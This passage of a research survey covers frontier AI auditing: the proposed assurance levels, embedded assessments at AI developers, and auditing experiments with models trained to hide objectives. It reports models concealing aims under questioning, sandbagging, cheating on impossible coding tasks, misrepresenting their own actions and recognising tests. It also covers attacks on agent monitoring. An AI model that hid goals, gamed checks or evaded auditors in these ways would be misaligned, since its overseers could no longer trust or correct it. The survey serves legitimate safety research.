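The proposal offers four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with some filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities, limited red-teaming, interviews about governance | Achievable now | Practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
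| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
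| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Physical tests of chips, rewards for whistleblowers, attempts to fool the auditors' own tools | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

The forecasts for the two highest levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They intend AAL-4 for uses such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

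An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might say that they repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could say that computing records rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

Auditors at the two lower levels assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them. A company that knew of a serious fault and steered the auditor away from it could therefore pass at either of the levels the proposal recommends for now. A broad list doesn't protect readers from this unless the auditor can also check that the company has disclosed everything that belongs on it.

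The scale raises breadth and depth together, which makes it less useful to an auditor with a fixed budget. AAL-2 covers more of the company than AAL-1 and examines it more closely, so an auditor who can afford more than AAL-1 but less than AAL-2 can't use the scale to decide whether to inspect more systems or spend longer on one. The scale also has no obvious place for a very deep audit of a single safeguard, though auditors have since carried out something close to that.

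### The forecasts by December 2026

AAL-1 needed little forecasting because METR had already reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work. AAL-2 was due by mid-2026. Auditors have now tried several parts of AAL-2, though usually one or two at a time.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues consider a three-week exercise at Anthropic in March to be the first assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems from inside the company (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). One METR employee attacked part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues count the investigation at OpenAI in July and August as the second. Also in August, AVERI tested a small Google model without either side revealing its secrets to the other, according to MINT Research.

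| Assessment | What it shared with AAL-2 | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | Close access to live internal systems | Only three weeks, one person and part of one safeguard |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | The agents' written reasoning, interviews with staff | Only six days on site and one incident, with no access to the main model |
| AVERI and Google, August | Protection for confidential material | Only one small model, with no examination of the company |

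METR's risk report on four developers was broader, but it covered only the danger of AI agents escaping control, whereas an AAL-2 audit would cover most of a company's safety practices.

The AAL-2 forecast has therefore come partly true. It predicted when such an audit would be feasible, so the absence of a complete example doesn't refute it. But it depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets, and the methods were still lacking in July. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that security standards for AI have multiplied while organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, finds that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

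The investigation at OpenAI also doesn't fit the scale well. The investigators had far more records of what agents had thought and done than an AAL-1 auditor would expect to receive, but they couldn't send questions to the main model, which an AAL-1 auditor can do from the start.

The forecast of AAL-3 for early 2027 depends on promises that the companies made later in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators access like that of employees. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously and produce a detailed public report at least every quarter. They would cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether its models pursue the intended goals. This would bring outsiders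 much closer to AAL-3, at which auditors may examine anything, although the minimum of three topics is still fairly narrow.

AAL-4 looks much further away. Its auditors must be able to trust their evidence even if the company makes every effort to cheat, but in AVERI's test, Google's own services helped certify that the computer was running the approved code.

### Auditors who write their own tests

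Under the proposal, auditors choose their own measures, decide how to bring out the behaviour they are looking for, and set the standard for success or failure. They may also change the scope during the audit, because some problems become visible only after it has started. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company keep its commitments "in form but not in substance".

The hypothetical nerve-agent filter passed under the White House accord because it blocked 72% of dangerous requests. Under this proposal, the auditor could test the filter with harder requests, decide that anything below 95% is inadequate and report a failure. If they then noticed that the filter didn't run on the company's internal tools, they could add those tools to the audit. If the company refused access without a good reason, they could draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial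 auditors sometimes do.

The company would have some protection too. It could correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor had missed, and have its objections recorded in the final audit file. An arbitrator could settle disputes.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria before seeing any results. This is hard to combine with the freedom to widen the scope. An auditor who runs forty extra tests after finding nothing in the planned ones will probably find an odd result by chance. One solution is to mark the added tests as exploratory and repeat any worrying result on new data. This takes more time, but it lets the auditor investigate an unexpected result without treating it as proof.

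### A life-cycle check tried on two systems

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University have tried a smaller version of the same idea. They examine one AI system instead of a whole developer, from the decision to build it through to its everyday use. They call this process "assurance" and keep "audit" for checks of a system's results, usually after its release. They also want assessors to help fix problems along the way.

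Their prototype has four instruments:

- a responsibility matrix, which sets out who should have done what at each stage
- an interview protocol, with questions for leaders, designers, developers, the people who deploy the system, its users and the people it affects
- a maturity matrix, which grades each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the outcome
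- a report template with four overall grades, the lowest of which says that the assessor had too little access to judge

The separate grades for process and outcome are useful because the two can differ. A team might consult every department about how a tool would fit into its work and still build one that slows everybody down. The team would get a high grade for process and a low one for outcome.

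The researchers tried the instruments on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people. The other was a tool for allocating housing at a public agency, where they interviewed seven. Each interview lasted one to two hours.

The firm had already abandoned the document tool. One interviewee said that it came from the "aggressiveness of [the] business" to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it would work. Another described "building something that no one was asking for". Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, who responded badly to the tool in testing. An audit of the accuracy of its tags might not have revealed that nobody wanted them.

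At the housing agency, a user who wanted to know how the tool would affect people needing homes had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, so some knowledge of earlier decisions had been lost. Kim and colleagues conclude that if money is short, an outside assessment may be most valuable at the very beginning, when the team can still drop a bad idea cheaply.

A few hours of broad questions exposed serious problems, which counts in favour of breadth, but the test was weak in several respects. The researchers collected no data, performance records or documents from either system, so they tried only the process half of their method. On their own grading scale, an assessor with so little material might have to report inadequate access. They also used the first system to help design the maturity matrix. No other assessor examined the same systems by a different method,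 and a sensible outsider might have heard the same complaints without the matrix.

Two experts from large financial companies saw a presentation of the framework and thought it was sound and easy to learn, but they hadn't used it. Some interviewees without technical training struggled with the questions. One housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all, and the researchers didn't interview any of those people.

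### Money and people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They call these estimates very uncertain, and judging by the OpenAI investigation, they may be low for some kinds of work. That investigation covered a single incident, and the investigators' use of AI models alone was worth about $400,000. This amount excludes salaries but is already within the estimated range for a complete AAL-1 audit.

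These costs are small for the largest developers. An audit costing $1 million would take 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where the Illinois law begins to apply, but 20% for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies might drop a product because they couldn't afford even a basic audit. They propose matching the level of audit to the risk and automating more of the work, although they expect auditors to need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the savings. The proposal is reasonable for large companies with dangerous models, but it offers little help to small companies that have them.

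Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI when they wrote, including government staff, whom companies can't simply hire. If a company-wide audit occupied 20 specialists, the six companies in the White House accord would need 120. Some experts would also have to stand aside, because many own shares in AI companies and the proposal would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit.

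The rules on auditors' independence could worsen the shortage. In other fields, an audit firm often has to keep each client below 10% or 15% of its fees, so that it can afford to lose one. A firm that audits only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and there are barely that many large developers for all audit firms to share. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

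They propose to increase the supply of auditors by having accounting, security and AI firms work together under one lead auditor, and by training academics, including graduate students, to do part of the work. Both ideas seem practical. A graduate student can learn to run a standard test in a few weeks, but the broadest audits also require a good deal of skill at recognizing when an executive's answer isn't credible, and that probably takes years to learn.

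### Keeping the company's secrets

A broad audit exposes more secrets than a narrow one, and auditors often need to see what the company most wants to hide. One remedy is to vet the auditors carefully, divide the secrets among them and have them work on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site allows tighter security than sending material out, although evaluators in the building may also come across secrets they weren't looking for. They suggest that the company could supervise the evaluators, which would help protect its secrets. But Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company can't watch the tests, because a company that saw them might prepare its next model for them.

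AVERI's experiment with Google avoided this conflict for one kind of test by keeping AVERI's questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI. The test ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Both sides first approved the code that would run inside it. Google then sent in the encrypted weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI sent in its encrypted questions. The enclave ran the model on the questions, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers.

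The results were promising. This trial used a commercial product, while a similar one in 2024 had used GPT-2, which was then five years old. MINT Research reports that the security measures added less than 5% to the computing cost, and that most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model that fitted on a single chip, and AVERI accepted in advance that it couldn't inspect all of the code. It gave its results to Google in confidence, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is.

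The enclave can also hide a list of questions and a set of weights, which are the easiest parts of a broad audit to seal off. When an auditor wants to read board minutes or ask an engineer why a test disappeared from the schedule, the enclave can't do much, and the company still has to trust the auditor.

### Too much discretion, or too little

If auditors set their own standards, two of them can reach opposite conclusions about the same company. One might require the nerve-agent filter to block 95% of dangerous requests, and another might accept 80%. A company that expected to fail the first auditor's test would try to hire the second. Frontier AI has no accepted, detailed criteria to prevent this, and New York's auditors couldn't even agree on how to calculate a ratio that the law defines.

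Brundage and colleagues also warn that rigid rules would turn audits into box-ticking. They want a public body to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial audits in the United States. Inspectors could give two teams the same evidence and see whether they agreed. If the teams disagreed about the filter, the body could set a common minimum, and auditors could still test for more.

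Financial auditing only partly supports this idea. Financial auditors see a company's most private records and follow detailed standards. The collapse of Enron led the United States to create a body to oversee them in 2002, but that body still finds auditors who follow procedures and miss the larger problem. Enron and the later scandal at the German payments company Wirecard showed that auditors with wide access can fail badly. Brundage and colleagues discuss both cases and put much of the blame on auditors' dependence on large clients, a problem that asking more questions does not solve.

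### Specialised audits and the gaps between them

Under the proposal, a single audit may specialise, provided that a company's audits together cover its models, hardware and governance. This removes much of the objection about cost and staff. A team of biologists can test a model's answers about viruses without learning to inspect a data centre, and a company doesn't have to hire one firm that is expert in everything.

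It also creates a new problem. Suppose one firm tests whether a developer's AI agents can break into computers and finds them very good at it. A second firm checks the server that holds the model's weights and finds it safe from outside attackers. A third reviews the safety committee and finds it diligent. All three findings are correct, but nobody has checked whether the company's own agents can reach the server. This is another case of safe parts in an unsafe assembly, caused here by how the company divided up the audits.

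Brundage and colleagues would make the lead auditor responsible for such gaps and give that auditor access to the findings of any security audit the company arranged separately. This works if one lead auditor has authority over the whole programme. If the developer commissions the three audits itself, as HireVue commissioned its two, it also decides which connections anyone examines. The proposal includes a public tracker that would show each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. The tracker would help outsiders more if it also listed the parts of the company that no auditor had yet inspected.

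## Experiments in searching for an unknown fault

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to pursue problems that nobody put on a list. After a real audit, however, nobody knows how many such problems the auditor missed. Researchers can measure this by training a fault into a model, giving the model to auditors without describing the fault, and counting how often the auditors find it.

### A model with a hidden aim

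In March 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the best-known experiment of this kind. They gave a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate the model.

The aim was to please reward models. Developers use a reward model during training to score a chatbot's answers, because people couldn't score enough of them. A reward model only imitates human judgement, so it can have biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. A chatbot that aims for high scores will put chocolate in every recipe, whether or not the user wants it.

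Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, who later built a copy of the model, describe three stages of training:

1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models.
2. They trained it to exploit most of these biases, but held a few back.
3. They trained it to conceal its aim under questioning.

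The finished model also exploited the biases that the researchers had held back from training, which suggests that it had learned the general aim as well as a set of habits. It recommended films, urged people to vote, asked for tips and wrote numbers with needless decimals. To win, a team had to find the single aim behind dozens of such odd behaviors.

Three teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth had only black-box access. Each team had up to three days. Only the three teams with fuller access found the aim.

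The winners tried to provoke behavior that would reveal the fault, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. A team that noticed the chocolate, for example, could search the training data for it and find the documents about reward models.

Three teams found a fault within days that nobody had described to them, which is encouraging for open-ended search. The evidence about access is weaker because only one team had restricted access, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. Marks and colleagues couldn't repeat the game with the same people because those people already knew the answer.

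### The same search by AI agents

AI agents can play the game many times, because each attempt starts without any memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the aim in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to an early theory. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop it.

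Access to the training data made a large difference. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors without the training data succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with interpretability tools that read the model's internals. A new tool that translates a model's internal activity into English raised their success rate to between 12% and 15%. The tool sometimes invents details, so an auditor needs other evidence before relying on its output.

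The game probably exaggerates how useful training data would be in a real audit. Marks and colleagues had planted the aim by training the model on documents about it, so a search of the data could find them. Anthropic points out that in a real model, the data responsible for a fault may be extremely rare, or no particular data may be responsible.

The copy of the model shows that one experiment proves little about methods. Marks and colleagues had some success with two techniques that need only black-box access. The model revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of results when they had it write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a passage describing "the assistant" from outside. Sheshadri and colleagues built their copy from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, planted the same aim and trained the model to conceal it, and both techniques failed almost every time.

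All four teams also received a faulty model, so the game couldn't show how often auditors would mistake a harmless model for a faulty one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed faulty and harmless models. The auditors knew which kind of fault to look for, but they classified only one of the five models correctly in 160 person-hours, and two of the five after another 80.

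### How Petri conducts a broad audit

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that lets AI models do most of the work of a broad audit. It works in four steps:

1. A researcher writes a scenario, often just a paragraph. It might put the model under test to work at a company, where it comes across evidence of wrongdoing while summarising documents for a meeting.
2. An auditor model invents the company, its staff and the documents, then plays the users and the software in a conversation with the model under test. If that model resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach.
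3. A judge model reads the conversation and scores it for many properties, such as deception and flattery.
4. People read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

For the launch, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 scenarios. In the scenario about wrongdoing, some models tried to report the company to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Few developers would have thought to include this behavior in a list of essential properties.

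The January 2026 round turned up another fault. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4 would do something nobody had asked for and then misrepresent what it had done when a user questioned it. A test for unrequested actions alone would have missed the misrepresentation.

The audits have grown since the launch:

| | Scenarios | Scale of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 111 | 14 models |
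| January 2026 | 181 | Two auditor models and three judges, giving 362 conversations and 1,086 judge's reports for each model tested |
| Current version | Over 170 | Up to 30 turns in each conversation, and 38 scored properties |

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, says a full audit typically takes a few hours and a "non-trivial API spend" (fees for using the models), but gives no price.

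Anthropic initially wrote the scenarios, ran the audit and ranked its own models against its competitors'. In the first round, its Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least misaligned model, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. A company that tests its own models has an advantage even if it is honest, because its staff tend to think of the same dangers when they train a model as when they test it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic rigged the result, and anyone can inspect the audit tool, Petri, and repeat the test. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders will regard the tool's results as neutral.

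Petri's audits are broad only in that they cover many kinds of model behaviour. They don't cover the developer's security, its decisions or what happens to real users. In the table of things to inspect at a chain of clinics, Petri would cover the row on model behaviour and perhaps part of the one on safeguards.

### Bloom and the measurement of one behaviour

Two months after Petri, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme released *Bloom*, a tool for testing a single behaviour in more depth (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A researcher first describes the behaviour, such as a model's tendency to favour itself when choosing between products. One AI agent interprets the description, a second writes scenarios that might elicit the behaviour, a third holds the conversations, and a judge scores them. The scores are used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

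The researchers measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour and model. Designing and running the tests took only a few days. They also gave models ten quirks and checked whether Bloom could distinguish those models from ordinary ones. It succeeded for nine. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much.

Suppose a model encourages users' delusions in 5% of the conversations where the subject comes up. A broad audit that runs two scenarios about delusions, each with two auditor models, produces four relevant conversations. The chance that at least one of them exposes the fault is 1 − 0.95^4, or 19%. With 100 conversations on that subject, the chance is over 99%.

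However, somebody has to suggest looking for delusions before Bloom can measure them. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri first to discover behaviours and then Bloom to measure how common they are. This is sensible, but in the example the first stage has an 81% chance of finding nothing, and the researcher would then have no reason to start the second. Anthropic has built Bloom into the latest version of Petri, which makes it easier to move from one to the other.

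### Errors by the judge and the auditor

An automated audit can go wrong if the judge misreads a conversation. Gupta and colleagues compared AI judges' scores with their own for 40 conversations. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the conversations much as the researchers did, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement). The next best scored 0.75. The researchers had refined their instructions by studying those two models' mistakes, which probably improved the two models' results. Some judges are also inconsistent. GPT-5 often gave the same conversation a different score when asked again.

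Petri's users often average the scores of several judges. This reduces random errors, but not errors that all the judges share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a study of AI judges in general, found that majority voting helped little because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

Researchers can correct for an AI judge's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines faults that AI judges miss in conversations with transaction-handling agents, argues for making this correction instead of only reporting the error rate. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 conversations. People check a sample and find that the judge catches half of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. If b is the true number of bad conversations, then 0.5b + 0.02(1,000 − b) = 100, so b is about 167. The judge has caught about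 83 of them and wrongly flagged about 17 good conversations. But to estimate the error rates, people have to read enough of the conversations themselves, which is the work the judge was supposed to save them.

The auditor model can distort the results even more than the judge. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether models cheat on impossible programming tasks, varying the auditor model and the background material it received. The table shows Grok 4.5's cheating score on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged over 20 conversations per figure.

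| Auditor model | No extra material | A real software project | Records of Grok 4.5 on a similar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The scores ranged from almost no cheating to almost constant cheating, even though the model under test and the panel of three judges stayed the same. The records came with a short summary of the earlier test, and most of the increase appeared when the auditor received only that summary. The auditor probably got ideas from it about how to tempt the model. When the researchers described the cheating scenarios differently, the records no longer had this effect. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours they studied, flattery and compliance with harmful instructions.

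A user who wanted a low score could therefore choose GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, and a rival who wanted a high one could choose Grok 4.5. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before relying on a result. Their three judges agreed only moderately with one another, and the researchers did not compare them with human judges.

Petri can still be useful for finding faults despite these results. If one auditor model gets Grok 4.5 to cheat and another doesn't, the cheating still happened. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may behave well or the auditor may not have tested it hard enough.

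### Hit rates on AuditBench

Marks and colleagues planted one fault in one model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess it, which gave 56 models.

They then had an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, examine each model. The investigator could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

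| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and the results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that adjusts the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

Allowing ten guesses is lenient, because an investigator could succeed by giving its client one correct suspicion and nine false ones. Someone would then have to check all ten.

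The success rates also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. With the hardest type, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which type a naturally occurring fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves clear traces in a model.

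In AuditBench, tools that read the models' internals helped the investigator less than the best black-box tools did. The interpretability tools that helped auditors in the earlier hidden-aim game had worked largely by leading them to training data, which the AuditBench investigator couldn't access. The investigator also used its tools poorly. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems, and a tool showed internal patterns related to programming competitions. The investigator didn't make the connection and asked generic questions about puzzles.

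Better tools have already raised the scores a little. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an addition to a model that trains it to report behaviours it has learned. With this help, the same kind of investigator found the planted fault 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best method in that comparison, so it still missed about two faults in five.

### The list of scenarios as a scope

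The investigator did slightly worse overall with Petri's results than without them. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this partly to Petri's standard scenarios, many of which give a model the chance to sabotage something important. The scenarios helped expose models that agreed with users' mistakes, which the investigator identified in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri's results and 17 of 64 without. But for models that withheld information to protect animals, its success fell from 60 of 64 attempts without Petri's results to 37 with them.

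The investigator did worse with Petri's results because it searched less, not because the animal-welfare models hid better. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the models about a third as often, and half the time it used its questions to follow up on possible problems Petri had flagged, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. A human auditor who receives a developer's list of likely risks could easily narrow their search in the same way, even if the contract allows a wider one.

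Even a long list of scenarios limits an audit's scope, because the choice of scenarios determines what the audit is likely to find. The mix of scenarios also affects the scores. If a third of them give a model a chance to deceive someone, the average deception score will be higher than if only a tenth do. Anthropic acknowledges that this mix is "largely arbitrary" and says that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A reader can't tell from a deception score of 0.02 how often a model will deceive people.

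Users can add their own scenarios, which is an advantage over a developer's fixed list, but the companies that supply the auditor models can also restrict the audit's scope. When Slater and colleagues tried to use GPT-5.6 Sol to test whether other models would obey harmful instructions, OpenAI's safeguards blocked many of the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, so the researchers had to leave that auditor out of their analysis. The restriction is reasonable because a criminal could send the same requests, but it removes some of the most dangerous subjects from the audit.

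An auditor searching for an unknown fault has to guess both the behaviour and the situation that brings it out. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, because it had no reason to say that it worked there. It did much better with a tool that had the model write messages from imaginary users. Some of these users mentioned working at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up the clue. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with one version of the model and 14 of 16 with another.

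*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that removes the need to guess the situation that triggers a behaviour. The researchers briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, while allowing only a small share of its parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour, even if it is hidden, picks it up faster than one that doesn't.

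Kane and colleagues tried this on the open model Qwen3.6, which sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. With only 5% of its numbers free to change, the model reached 64% of the level of false claims it reached with all of them free. For two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in Qwen3.6, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. But the auditor still has to suspect false claims before testing for them, and needs permission to train the model. They haven't yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

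### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual, so even a perfect list of scenarios can make it look safer than it is. Anthropic used its translation tool to look for signs that recent Claude models suspected they were being tested. In a test of whether a model would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files, the tool's output suggested that the model suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations with users.

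Petri's conversations have often been easy to distinguish from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI judge pairs of programming conversations, one from Petri and one from real use, and asked which was real. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would choose Petri's about 50% of the time. It chose Petri's 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor model could use real instructions, tools and software projects.

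That is a large improvement, but the method works best for ordinary situations. In a scenario where a model learned that it would soon be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, the borrowed material alone left the figure near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the material as well brought it to 19.3%. A dramatic situation looks like a test even when the details are convincing. The judge even mistook some real conversations for tests, particularly when users had asked for something harmful. This problem is worst for the rare, high-stakes faults that worry frontier developers most.

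Making tests more realistic can also make a fault harder to find. The January 2026 version of Petri placed its temptations later in the conversation, among mundane material. This change and a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor together reduced the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%. But some of the models then overlooked the temptation, so those conversations didn't test how they would respond to it.

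Researchers disagree about whether models behave differently in more realistic tests. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Slater and colleagues found that two models cheated much less when the auditor, Grok 4.5, had a real software project to work from, which also made the conversations more realistic. They suggest that the models may take fewer shortcuts in realistic work, or that the project may have given the auditor less freedom to invent a good temptation. These explanations have very different consequences for safety. Anthropic now offers Dish, an addition to Petri that runs tests with the same instructions and software a model has in real use.

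### Which part of the work is cheap

Automation has greatly reduced the labour needed to hold test conversations. No human team could simulate the users, software and company documents in 362 long conversations within a few hours. A small organisation with no special access to a developer can now look for faults across a wide range of behaviour, if the model is publicly available and the organisation can pay the fees.

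People still have to do much of the rest. At 20 minutes each, reading all 362 conversations would take one person about 120 hours. The judge's scores can reduce the number of conversations to read, but then the reader depends on the judge not to leave out anything important. The investigators of OpenAI's agents had the same problem with their AI analysts. An earlier Anthropic agent for broad searches found seven of ten planted behaviours, but Anthropic says it did so by producing many possibly worrying conversations for a person to review.

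An auditor with more money can also test somewhat more deeply by repeating each scenario, using several auditor models and measuring anything suspicious with Bloom. This works well for a fault that appears occasionally in a situation the scenarios already cover. But it won't expose the model that flatters Anthropic's staff if none of the simulated users claims to work there.

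## An experiment on what access, data and computing power buy an auditor

Many auditors say they can't do their job properly without seeing inside a developer's models, but developers often resist giving outsiders that access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared how much an auditor gains from such access with the gain from more data or computing power. The results depended heavily on what the auditor was looking for.

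### The dispute over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should see more than a model's outputs. The main reason it gives is that a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so a limited number of tests can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out.

With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the model's output, to search for an input that makes the model fail instead of guessing at one. Fine-tuning can bring out a harmful ability that the developer has trained the model not to show. The model's internals may also reveal what information it uses. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. A black-box auditor would have to test for this by trying many conversations.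 Finding no trace in the model's internals of whether a user was conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence that it doesn't pander.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. They warn that a developer who knows the black-box tests in advance can correct the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

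The blogger mathbabe, a practising auditor, replied within weeks. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) argues that auditors don't have to invent inputs, because they can use all the historical data on how a system treated real people. In mathbabe's view, an auditor's job is to establish whether something is going wrong, finding the cause is the job of the engineers who will fix it, and an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, mathbabe doesn't care how it reasons.

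This is a good defence of audits like the ones New York City requires of hiring software, where the software has already scored thousands of applicants. It works less well for an unreleased model, which has no history, or for a fault so rare that it hasn't happened yet.

### A grid of resources

Goyal and colleagues turned the dispute into something they could measure. Their method has seven steps:

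1. Choose a property to audit, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates.
2. Choose a measure of how well the auditor does.
3. Build an auditor. Here it is a small neural network, called a probe, which receives whatever a human auditor could see and produces a verdict. The researchers train it on examples with known answers and test it on others.
4. Choose the resources to vary and several amounts of each.
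5. Train and test the auditor with every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with different designs of auditor and keep the best score for each combination, so that a clumsy design doesn't make a resource look useless.
7. Draw curves that join the combinations with equal scores, like contour lines on a map.

The curves show how much of one resource an auditor needs to make up for having less of another. Suppose an auditor does as well with 100 answers and a view of the model's internals as with 2,000 answers alone. A developer who wanted to keep the internals secret could offer 1,900 more answers instead. If no number of answers gives the same result, the developer can't make up for withholding the internals by offering more answers.

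The resources were the same in all three tasks. Data meant the number of queries or answers the auditor had. Computing power meant the size of the auditor's network, measured in adjustable numbers. For access, the auditor first saw the model's output, then also the score or probabilities behind it, and finally also the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. The researchers revealed these layers from the output back towards the input.

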